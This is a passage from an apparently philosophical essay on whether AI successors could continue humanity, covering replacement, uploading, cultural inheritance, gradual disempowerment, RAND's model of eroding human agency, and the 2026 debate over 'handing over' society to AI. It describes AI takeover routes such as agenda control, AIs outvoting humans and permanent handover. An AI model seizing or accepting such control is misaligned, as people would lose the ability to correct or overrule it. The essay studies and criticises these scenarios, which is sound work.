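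Loyalty of this kind also depends on who counts as "us". Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks why "us" could not include superintelligent AI. Panickssery herself would accept very gradual change if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next. She compares this to humans evolving from chimps. She contrasts it with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

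### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to resist replacement that applies to much more than our own species. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes his three grounds for this bias. A thing may matter to someone because of her relationship to it, as a house does if her parents lived there. It may deserve to be valued as the particular thing it is, apart from how much value it has. And people should accept some things as given rather than try to improve them.

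The second ground answers a challenge from Shiller, who asks his critics what valuable trait people have that artificial beings could not. He can think only of naturalness, which he considers an arbitrary thing to prize so highly. On Cohen's view, people need no such trait to be worth preserving. Someone who loves an old painting can admit that a new one would be more beautiful and still refuse to paint over the old one. By the same reasoning, people could admit that artificial lives would be better and still want humanity to go on.

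But painting over a picture destroys it, while Shiller's peaceful plan destroys no living person, and human generations already give way to new ones. Cohen's attitude counts against replacement only if what we value is humanity as a whole. According to Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, some philosophers think people can value humanity in this way.

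Philosophers also disagree about what would justify the attitude. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three justifications and favours one he calls object-affecting conservatism. If what matters is how an act affects a particular valuable object, defenders of humanity have to show that a species or civilisation is such an object, in addition to the people in it.

Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that even a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating a thing's historical significance as a source of its value. In the earlier example, humanity's history would then have to be worth more than 120 points in each generation to outweigh certain gains from replacement. Cohen didn't think his bias should always outweigh other considerations, so his view doesn't rule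 out replacement if the gain is large enough.

Shiller could also meet much of this objection by allowing a few humans to remain. In the example, one human and eighteen artificial beings would use all 100 units and have a total welfare of 188, only 12 less than full replacement. That might satisfy someone who wanted to preserve the species, but not someone who valued human civilisation, because a few humans would preserve only a small part of it.

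### Frick and the value of humanity itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that more happy lives are better, which would favour replacement if artificial beings could be happier and more numerous. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder or a great work of art may be. On this view, extra welfare for the successors doesn't make up for the loss of humanity, because humanity's value is not just the sum of its members' welfare.

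Frick also discusses the "Intuition of Neutrality", the idea that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. If this is right, twenty artificial lives are not better than ten merely because there are more of them. The philosopher John Broome objected that such neutrality is "greedy". If a policy hurts existing people but also adds new happy ones, some versions of the intuition make the outcomes with and without the policy impossible to rank, so the harm no longer makes the policy worse. Critics of the Total View who ignore additional lives therefore face difficulties of their own.

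Handfield doubts that the survival of a species is good in itself. He compares two possible histories with the same number of equally good lives. In one, a population about the size of New York's dies out fairly soon. In the other, a population about the size of that of Swindon, an English town, lasts much longer. He sees no reason to prefer either history. This is a good argument against valuing the length of a species' existence for its own sake, but it has less force against Frick, since someone can want to preserve a great painting without thinking that it gets better with every century it lasts.

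A more serious difficulty is what "humanity" means. Frick imagines successive human generations that don't know any earlier one existed. He says the species survives, but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, observes that this makes humanity sound almost like a corporate entity, independent of the people in it.

If humanity includes shared memory and culture, a token population of humans may not be enough to preserve it. But artificial beings might then preserve some of it by remembering our history and continuing our work. Frick's view gives us a strong reason not to let humanity disappear, but it counts against Shiller only to the extent that artificial successors could not preserve humanity.

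### Whether people could consent to extinction

Shiller rules out force and argues about what living people should agree to, so their lack of consent doesn't refute his thesis. It does count against building humanity's replacement without asking them, and it raises the question of whether humanity could ever die out with everyone's agreement.

Torres describes a test that Finneron-Burns drew from contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this test, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permitted extinction if allowing it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of living people. A world where everybody freely decided not to have children would pass, but a plan that most people welcomed and a minority dreaded could fail, because the minority would suffer effects they had not chosen.

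Universal agreement would be hard to get and harder to maintain. Suppose that 99% of a population of 8 billion had no children, while the remaining 80 million people had three per couple. If all the children survived and their descendants did the same, the population would pass 8 billion again within twelve generations. Peaceful extinction would therefore fail unless nearly everyone kept agreeing to it, or unless artificial beings used so much land and energy that the people who refused ran short. In the second case, nobody would have been killed or sterilised, but a plan they rejected would still have deprived the minority of a future. Shiller's premise that the resources should go to the artificial beings makes this conflict likely.

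Torres holds, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. People with this view would not object to a truly voluntary extinction. But the view offers little support for Shiller, because if a future with nobody in it is not bad, people have no obvious duty to fill it with happier beings.

The harm of a gradual extinction would also fall mainly on people who had no part in the decision. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks people should stop having children, accepts that the last generation's lives might be miserable enough to justify creating a few more people so that humanity could be phased out. Shiller expects artificial companions to spare the last humans from loneliness, and perhaps they would. But a population can become too small to sustain itself. Torres puts that threshold somewhere between 150 and 40,000 people.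 People born after that point could not keep humanity going even if they wanted to, because their ancestors would already have made the choice.

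## What must continue for humanity to continue

Suppose the last humans die peacefully, and machines go on playing human music and adding to human mathematics. Some people would say that humanity had ended, and others that it had taken a new form. The two groups could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about which part of humanity has to persist, such as the biological lineage, individual people, culture and values, or the projects that give people's lives meaning now.

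Everyone who was alive in 1850 has died, and most people today reject much of what people believed then, yet humanity has continued. A criterion for humanity's continuation is therefore too strict if it implies that humanity has already ended.

### Dying out, evolving and leaving successors

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction:

- Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever.
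- Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction happens if humans have successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, our extinction would be terminal and final. If people gradually died out and intelligent machines succeeded us, it would be terminal but not final. Torres also considers an AI that kills everyone because its only goal is to make paperclips. Our extinction would not be final, because the AI would technically be our successor. But it would be normative as well as terminal, because a world of paperclips contains nothing that people value.

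An observer could tell whether terminal or final extinction had occurred by checking who was left, but normative extinction depends on what successors ought to be like. Two people could therefore watch the same machines take over and disagree about whether normative extinction had occurred.

It is hard to know what people mean when they say they oppose human extinction, because they may define humanity differently. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that one person may want to preserve our species while another would be content to see a better species replace it. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would include any new moral agents that people create. On either definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish without humanity going extinct. Neither definition makes it acceptable to kill anyone, but someone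 who hears a warning about "extinction" may wrongly assume that the speaker wants biological humans to survive.

A species can also disappear by gradually evolving into another, which biologists call phyletic extinction. Each generation could have bred with the one before it, but the latest could not breed with its distant ancestors. There is no last generation, and nobody dies because of the change. The species we descend from presumably disappeared this way, and few people regard that as a tragedy.

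Genetic engineering could make a similar change much faster. Torres imagines that a new species of modified "posthumans" arises within one or two generations and that the remaining *Homo sapiens* then die out. The human line continues through the modified families, but the unmodified humans go extinct in the ordinary sense. Torres calls the hope that both groups would live side by side the "coexistence view", as opposed to the "replacement view".

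Continuity of lineage could mean staying the same species or having descendants. Descent is the better criterion, because requiring the same species would make slow evolution a catastrophe even if it harmed nobody. Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, suspects that people in the West would care very little about no longer belonging to the species if they could still feel, think, speak and judge. He offers no survey, but people who would accept a genetic cure for their children's diseases already value their children's health more than keeping the genome as it is.

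Descent alone is not enough either. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes three cases in which the species survives but, she argues, humanity does not. In the first, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the second, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman with no prospect of rebuilding the population. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

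The virus is the most convincing of these examples, because it would remove nearly everything that distinguishes us from other animals. The example of wretched lives is the least convincing, because huge numbers of people have lived through slavery and famine without ceasing to be part of humanity. Humanity can survive without flourishing, even though flourishing is a reason to want it to survive.

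Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity would end if machines replaced people, even if the machines could do everything people do. She requires human bodies because people feel kinship with their own kind, which is a form of partiality to humans. But kinship may not always depend on a human body. If a woman's mind ran on a computer and her children still recognised their mother in it, they would probably feel closer to her than to a stranger with a human body.

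### Whether a person can outlive her brain

Whether the children would be right depends on what makes someone the same person over time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit based his account on psychological links. Two stages of a life are directly connected when, for example, the later person remembers what the earlier one did or carries out what she intended. They are psychologically continuous when overlapping chains of such connections join them. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was five, but she remembers much of her life at 60, when she remembered much of her life at 40, and so on back to childhood.

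Parfit argued that these links are what matters in survival, whatever causes them. He imagined a machine that records every cell of his body, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars, with his memories, character and plans. A newer machine leaves him alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he will die within days while the replica lives on. Parfit thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica would continue his mental life, though most people feel that the man on Earth is simply about to die.

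The standard objection is that a copy is not the original. If a machine scans a woman's brain without harming her and starts an emulation of it, there are two people. She can be in pain while the emulation is comfortable. Since the emulation is not her while she is alive, killing her does not seem to turn it into her.

Chalmers, who had proposed the extended mind thesis with Clark, looked for a way around this in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He imagined that surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months, his whole brain is artificial, and at no point has there been a second person. The argument is short:

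1. A person survives when working replacements take over 1% of his brain.
2. If he survives every such step, he survives all 100.
3. So the person with the fully artificial brain is the person who began the process.

The first step resembles what already happens to patients with implants, although no implant yet performs all the functions of the tissue around it. The second is open to doubt because small changes can add up. A heap of sand stops being a heap if all its grains are removed one at a time, even though no single removal seems to make the difference. Chalmers's best support is an argument about consciousness. If the man lost his inner life, it would have to either vanish suddenly at one replacement or fade while he kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both implausible and thought that the man's consciousness would continue throughout.

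If the man survives a replacement that takes 100 months, he presumably also survives one that takes 100 minutes. As the replacement gets faster, it becomes hard to distinguish from destroying his brain and building a copy. So either he dies at some speed, or copying is less deadly than the objection assumes. Chalmers was confident that people could survive gradual uploading but less sure about destructive uploading. His caution seems right, because someone who waits for the gradual method loses little if Parfit was correct and avoids death if he was wrong.

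Neither method was close to possible for people in 2026. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Researchers used it to build a simple model that predicted which neurons control feeding and grooming. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as the strength of each connection and how chemicals in the brain change it. Some people are planning ahead anyway. According to Torres, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was one of 25 people who had signed up by 2018 to have their brains preserved by a company called Nectome.

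Even perfect emulation would preserve individual people, which is different from preserving humanity. The survival of particular people can't be necessary for humanity to continue, because it has continued as each generation died. Their survival may not be sufficient either, since a million copies of one emulated engineer would keep her very safe but preserve little of humanity beyond what she knew and cared about.

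### Whether AI can inherit a culture

A language model learns from what millions of people wrote, so it draws on far more of human culture than any one brain contains. Mantella thinks we are more likely to leave behind an AI that some people regard as our "spiritual heir" than to all move our minds onto servers. The AI researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in such machines was relying on this kind of cultural inheritance.

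The case that AI could continue human culture begins with how people inherit it. Children learn from what other people say, do and write, rather than by copying their parents' minds, and they become part of the culture when they can carry it on. Language models can also use what they have read to write a new story in an old style or apply a legal principle to a case that nobody foresaw. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 built on methods that people had developed over centuries.

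Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argued in *Machine culture* (2023) that intelligent machines already affect every part of cultural evolution, by producing new variations, transmitting them and influencing which ones spread. When Go players study a program's moves and teach them to their students, machines become part of how the game's tradition is passed on.

On the other side, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argued in *Science* (2025) that large AI models are cultural technologies, like writing, print and markets, that help people use information other people have created. On their view, a model is less like a new generation than like a library, which makes human culture available without being a member of it.

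A historian may know more about Aztec religion than most Aztecs did, but she has not inherited it, because she doesn't worship their gods or raise her children to. Models can similarly know human values without inheriting them. Their training data includes arguments for and against slavery, and they can state either side well. Developers then train them to favour some values over others, so the values a model endorses depend on its developers' choices as well as on that data. Much of culture was also never written down, such as how a particular family comforts its children.

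Two imaginary worlds without people illustrate the difference between knowing a culture and keeping it up. In one, machines can answer any question about Haydn's string quartets, but nobody asks. In the other, machines meet to play the quartets, argue about the tempo, compose new ones and object when one of them plays carelessly. The first world has an excellent archive of a musical tradition, but the machines in the second have a good claim to be the tradition's heirs, at least if they are conscious and somebody hears the music.

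The machines in both worlds could have learned from the same writing, so training on human culture is not enough to make AI its heir, though it doesn't rule that out. In late 2026, agents mostly work on tasks that people choose, so there is little evidence of what they would keep up on their own.

Continuity of values is harder to define because human values have changed so much. If machines had to share the exact values of 2026 to continue humanity, our great-grandchildren probably wouldn't qualify either. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Mantella discusses, avoided this problem by focusing on the capacity for morality. He thought we had a duty to ensure that beings capable of moral order continue to exist. Ord's view is similar, since he is willing to count new moral agents as part of humanity.

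To continue humanity, successors must be moral agents with some historical link to our values. If aliens with a strong sense of right and wrong settled on an empty Earth, they would be moral agents, but they would have no such link. Our descendants may reject many of our beliefs, but they will have started from those beliefs and found reasons to change them. An AI could do this too if it learned human values and then revised them by argument. If its values came from an error in its training, it would lack this link, even if it could recite moral philosophy.

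### The afterlife that other people provide

What people do now also gives them a stake in the future. A researcher who will not live to see a disease cured may still find her work worthwhile because someone else will finish it. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what we value depends on the "afterlife", by which he meant the lives of others on Earth after one's own death.

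Scheffler asks the reader to imagine living a long, normal life while knowing that all human life will end 30 days after her death. The disaster itself would not shorten her life or cause her pain, yet Scheffler expects that she would grieve and that many of her projects would seem pointless. He concludes that people care about more than their own experiences and want what they value to last.

The reader's children and friends would die in this disaster, which might explain her grief. So Scheffler gives a second case, in which everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but no more people are born. He thinks many people would still despair, and so would be mourning strangers who will never exist.

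These are predictions about feelings, and people's reactions would vary. Someone looking after a sick friend or playing the piano for pleasure might find that little had changed. Scheffler's argument is strongest for work meant to outlast the worker. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, gives a modest version of the idea. He sees no impersonal reason for humanity to end later rather than sooner, but he recognises that people want successors who will think about them and their work.

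Nothing in this wish obviously requires the successors to be biological. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that machines could fill the role and might do it better. By artificial offspring he means manufactured beings that perceive the world much as we do and share many of our values, but are less vulnerable to disease and injury. His argument has five steps:

1. The collective afterlife, which consists of the lives that continue after we die, is an important source of meaning in our lives.
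2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to sustain what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely than having biological offspring to secure a collective afterlife that sustains meaning and value.
5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

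Unlike Shiller, Danaher is concerned with the people alive now, who would gain meaning from the project, and he does not ask anyone to stop having children. But the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, says he has met people in AI who avoid having a "bio baby" because it might attach them to the biological world.

Danaher calls the fourth premise the crux, and his best evidence for it concerns the very long run. The Sun will eventually destroy the Earth, and people are badly equipped to leave. They need air, water and food, radiation harms them, and they die too soon for journeys between stars. Artificial beings could avoid these limits. But few people despair that the Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years. If such a distant end takes little meaning from our lives now, preventing it would not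 add much. Danaher replies that philosophers disagree about whether an eventual end matters, so it is wise to guard against the possibility that it does when doing so has no apparent downside.

Over the next few centuries, biological offspring look more reliable than artificial ones. People have always had children, while nobody has yet made artificial offspring of the kind Danaher describes. Two of his other arguments for premise 4 are that artificial offspring would spare women the burdens of pregnancy and might suffer less than human children. Those would be advantages, but they would not make it more likely that anyone will be here in 500 years.

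A weaker premise is easier to defend. Suppose that biological offspring have an 80% chance of securing a collective afterlife over some period and artificial offspring have a 50% chance. If the two fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The less reliable route still raises the chance from 80% to 90%, because a pandemic that killed every human would leave the robots unharmed. But the gain disappears if building artificial offspring has more than about an 11% chance of destroying both humans and robots, since 0.89 × 0.9 is about 0.8. Danaher accepts that smarter machines might be dangerous and wants people to proceed carefully and pursue both routes in parallel. His argument supports artificial offspring as a backup if the danger is small enough, which is a weaker conclusion than premise 4.

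The offspring also have to resemble us in the right ways. Danaher wants their abilities to be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, so that they still care about our projects. This may be hard, because human-level machines would probably be far better than people at some things. Somebody would have to limit the offspring's abilities, and keep doing so as better designs became possible.

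Beings with robust health might also have no use for some of our projects. Danaher illustrates Scheffler's thought with a person who finds a cure for cancer just before everyone dies, so nobody is left to need it. Beings that could not get cancer would not need it either. Danaher relies on the examples of scientific knowledge, art and the effort to reduce suffering, which would carry over better.

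He is less persuasive about consciousness. He argues that we infer that other people are conscious only from their behaviour, and that we should judge artificial offspring the same way. But other people also have brains like ours and the same evolutionary history. A machine trained on human writing could talk convincingly about its feelings because people wrote about theirs, so its words are weaker evidence of consciousness than a person's.

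To show that artificial beings could sustain meaning, Danaher repeats the doomsday case with a next generation made up only of them. He expects a reader who learned that they would all perish 30 days after her death to feel a similar despair. This may show that we would be sorry to lose them once we had accepted them as our heirs, but the infertility case would better test whether we would accept them. If people who could no longer have children would be consoled by knowing that artificial beings would take over their work, then such beings can supply at least part of what Scheffler thinks we need. Probably some people would be consoled and others would feel that strangers had taken their place.

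### Five futures and four criteria

The four criteria conflict on some possible futures but not others. In the table, "lineage" means biological descent, and "persons" means the survival of people alive when the change begins.

| Future | Lineage | Persons | Culture and values | Present projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually modified humans | Yes, even if they become a new species | As much as in ordinary life, or more if they live longer | Probably, with changes | Probably |
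| Emulations of particular people | No | Yes for Parfit; disputed if each is only a copy | Yes, if enough different people are emulated | Yes, except those that need a body |
| AI trained on human culture | No | No | Only if it keeps the culture up | Only if it cares about them |
| AI with alien values | No | No | No, apart from records | No |
| Humans who survive without influence | Yes | Yes | In private life, perhaps; not in shaping society | Personal ones, perhaps; few shared ones |

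An AI with alien values fails every test. People who disagree about what humanity is can therefore agree that this future would be humanity's end, and they don't need to settle that question before trying to prevent it. Gradual modification passes most tests, as long as people still care about what came before them.

The criteria conflict most over emulations. Someone who cares about descent would see a world of emulations as the end of humanity, while a follower of Parfit might see it as the first time anyone had escaped death. AI trained on human culture could preserve much of that culture without preserving any people.

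No single criterion can decide whether humanity continues without implications that are hard to accept. If only descent mattered, humanity would survive a virus that destroyed everyone's ability to reason. If only the survival of particular people mattered, humanity would have ended many times already, because earlier generations have died. If only culture mattered, the death of every living person would be no loss to humanity as long as machines continued the culture. Present projects are also a poor standard, because our descendants may have good reasons to abandon them, as we abandoned the crusades.

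Until now, the same children have carried on the human lineage, learned the culture and taken over unfinished work, so the word "humanity" could cover all three. AI and emulation could separate them, and the ordinary meaning of the word does not settle which should keep the name. It is more useful to ask what a particular future would preserve, who would lose by it and whether anyone could recover what was lost. People can agree on the answers even if they disagree about whether the result is still humanity.

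The future in which people survive without influence shows why a future's details matter more than its name. KunYuan, the founder of an AI start-up in Singapore, describes people who still click, sign and approve everything, although AI has already made their judgements for them. Nobody has died in this future and children are still being born, so anyone who treated lineage or personal survival as decisive would have to say that humanity had come through unharmed.

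## Handing decisions to AI while humans live on

If citizens approve whatever AI has decided, their country still has people, elections and a government, but it has lost collective self-government, people's ability to decide together where their society is going.

People could lose influence over society's direction in two ways. In gradual disempowerment, they lose it gradually as institutions come to need them less, without anyone deciding this should happen. In a handover, people deliberately transfer decisions about society's direction to AI. Both could have the same result, but a handover at least gives people a chance to refuse.

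### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the first possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they need the cooperation of the people inside them. Workers can leave a bad employer, and an official can refuse an outrageous order. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

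Labour's share of income falls as machines replace workers. People then lose influence as customers too, because buyers affect what firms produce in proportion to what they spend. If households account for $60 of every $100 spent, most firms have to please them, but if that falls to $5, a firm can do very well by selling computing power and energy to other firms. Managers also start to hand purchasing and investment decisions to AI, since a company that waits for human approval reacts more slowly.

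Ways of life that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them. AI can produce and spread ideas without suffering from their effects, so harmful ideas could last longer. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the writer Jack Despain Zhou describes what may be an early sign of AI shaping culture. He keeps noticing the style of Anthropic's model Claude in conference slides, videos and articles by people with serious credentials, and he fears that a "symphony of voices" has collapsed into one. This is one reader's impression, and he also names people who make original art with language models.

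The state is probably the most important of the three. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) explains that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and have therefore had to bargain with them. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, software could do the officials' work, and data centres could supply the revenue that now comes from people's labour. In August 1991, a coup attempt by hardliners in Moscow collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, but machines might carry out such an order. Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team but was giving his own views, warns that people can be losing power even if they still vote.

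Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one system to speed up losses in the others. Companies that earn most of the income can lobby for laws that favour automation, and a government that depends on taxes from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. Voters who get their news and advice from AI may come to see this as normal. People usually correct one system through another, for example by electing a government that will restrain companies, but this fails if the government depends on those companies. The loss could therefore become permanent without any AI trying to seize power.

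Critics can reply that AI could also make ordinary people more powerful. An assistant loyal to its user could explain a proposed law to her, warn her that she was losing influence and help her organise with others. But loyal assistants would not end competition. Even if every firm's AI faithfully serves its owner, each may advise dismissing staff before rivals do. A citizen with one assistant would also face companies and ministries with thousands.

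Many people already have political influence without working. Pensioners are powerful voters in many countries, but those countries still need their children's labour. Oil-funded states are a closer comparison, because they can fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens, and many of them are autocracies. Norway has stayed democratic, probably because its democracy was well established before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Its example suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes, but it can't show what would happen if the government no longer needed human soldiers or officials either.

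The argument also assumes that institutions serve people reasonably well now. Someone who thinks institutions already put output before people would expect AI to continue an old decline more than to start a new one. But this view gives no reason to expect a better outcome.

The evidence so far suggests that any decline in human influence is slow. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's view that people who expected AI to displace humanity would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment by now, had they known what today's AI can do. This counts against forecasts of a rapid collapse, but it is much weaker evidence against a gradual one, which would look fairly harmless in its early years. The theory of gradual decline fits both good news and bad, however, so it is hard to test unless someone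 can measure human influence directly.

### RAND's model of eroding agency

Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, researchers at the American think tank RAND, have tried to model how such influence could shrink. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity that lets people set and pursue everything else they value. The model applies social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to the agency of groups. It represents a group by its decisive coalitions, which are sets of members who can settle a matter if they agree. Boudreaux and Moon added AIs to such groups in small steps and tracked the numbers of humans and AIs in the decisive coalitions.

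They identified three ways people could lose agency. A nine-member planning board can illustrate all three. It decides by majority, so any five members who agree can settle a case.

Boudreaux and Moon call the first way disenfranchisement, or automating people out of decisions. Suppose the board used to judge 1,000 applications a year and software now handles 950 of them. Each member's vote counts as much as before, but only in the remaining 50 cases.

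In AI enfranchisement, AIs in effect become members of the group that makes decisions. If AIs hold four of the seats in a nine-member group that decides by majority vote, the five humans can still win by voting together. Giving a fifth seat to an AI looks like the earlier replacements but has a much larger effect, because the AIs can then outvote all the humans, who need at least one AI's support to win any vote.

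Agenda control is the subtlest way of handing decisions to an AI. Suppose a board keeps its nine human members, each with a vote, but an AI chooses which three of 200 building designs they see. If all nine would have preferred a design that the AI left out, they can't choose it and won't know it existed.

The model shows how thousands of sensible decisions to delegate could add up to a society in which no human really decides anything. It does not show that this will happen, and Boudreaux calls the end state hypothetical. He gives three reasons people might be unable to recover from it: the AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complex and expensive.

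RAND is developing "agency audits" that could track warning signs, such as how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decisions the AI handles. Override rates are hard to interpret because people overrule a system less often both when they stop paying attention and when it becomes more accurate. An auditor could distinguish these cases by planting errors among the recommendations and counting how many of those errors people catch.

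Boudreaux now writes down his ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

### Alexander's five versions of handover

Some people think humanity should deliberately hand control to an AI that it has good reason to trust. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten defended this possibility in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". According to the summary in Parekh (2026), *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism because supporters of handover still put human interests first. They think that aligned AIs, which reliably pursue the goals people meant them to have, might serve those interests best if they were in control. Alexander finds this view plausible.

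His five versions are called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest very different amounts of power. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them. The Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic, removed elected governments several times and later returned power to civilians. Presidents and parliaments govern continuously, but usually under a constitution. A person could therefore welcome an AI that only prevented wars but reject one that wrote the tax code.

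In the fifth version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo quotes this passage in *Handing over humanity* (2026) and thinks Alexander favours this version. She doubts anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. People would have to judge a mind far more capable than their own, and if they were wrong, they might have no chance to correct the mistake.

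Handing government to AI is easiest to defend if government is a service. People want safe streets, good hospitals and fair courts, and few of them care who provides these. Most citizens never meet the officials who govern them. On this view, if AI could do the job more cheaply and with less corruption, there would be no more reason to insist on human ministers than on human lift operators.

This is a good argument for automating administration, but a less convincing one for letting AI decide what the administration should aim for. Suppose two cities have equally efficient AI, and one wants free buses while the other wants lower taxes. Neither city has made a mistake that a more intelligent planner could correct. An AI could ask the residents and do what most of them wanted, but then they would still be governing themselves. A full handover begins when the AI's judgement prevails even though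 the residents disagree with it.

### Consent and the value of ruling oneself

Teslo's main objection concerns consent. In the version of handover she hears about most often, people live comfortably in a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide". She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. One AI developer told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying. His choice of the less bad of two outcomes isn't consent either, and most people have had no part in deciding whether those would be the only two.

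A worldwide referendum would only partly answer this objection. If 70% voted for handover, the other 30% would have to accept it, as minorities do after any vote. But after an ordinary vote, the minority can campaign to reverse the result and people born later can vote differently, whereas a permanent handover would leave neither group able to change the decision.

Zhou argues that there is no single human will to hand over. He regards every person, group and AI as a coalition of competing wills, so any permanent peace would make some of them permanent losers, and he thinks they would be right to reject their disempowerment. But governments also have to choose between people who disagree, and few people conclude that all government is illegitimate. His argument is therefore much stronger against a ruler whose decisions are permanent than against one that people can replace.

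An older objection would apply even if everyone agreed and the AI governed perfectly. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill rejected the saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be found. He thought that people who never had a say in their common affairs would decline in both intellect and capacity for action. On this view, self-government is a capacity whose value lies partly in exercising it, just as a pianist gets something from playing that a more skilled machine can't give her.

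Even if casting one vote among millions is not much of an exercise, people also govern themselves on juries, in trade unions and on school boards, where one person's argument can change the result. An AI ruler might leave these in place, though they would then decide only what it allowed them to decide. Still, most people would probably accept AI government if it were the only way to prevent a war that would kill millions. Mill's argument shows that something is lost even under an excellent ruler, but not that the loss always outweighs what people gain.

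Most people seem to oppose handing decisions to AI, although few polls have asked about it directly. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls the idea extremely unpopular. Koenfucius (2026), in *Rule by AI*, mentions a poll in which a large majority rejected a carefree life as well-cared-for pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. The wording makes it hard to tell whether respondents were rejecting AI rule or the humiliating comparison to pets. A more useful poll would ask separately about defence, courts, taxes and hospitals, and about reversible and permanent handovers.

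Opinion among specialists may be very different. Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the leading companies accepts some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks, so the estimate shows that the view is easy to find there but not how common it is.

### The dispute in November 2026

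Ball had raised the subject publicly in a lecture at Harvard in October, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He used the phrase for a belief in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people share this belief because they feel the replacement is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball rejects the belief and wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities, but he admitted he could be wrong. If autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones, he said, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

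On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if curing cancer meant losing all agency and control over the future, that would be "a terrible sales pitch". Both men run AI programmes that compete with Anthropic's, so neither is neutral.

The row began on 25 November, when Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Mills cites unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills doesn't say how many employees hold this view or which decisions they have in mind. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued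 for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

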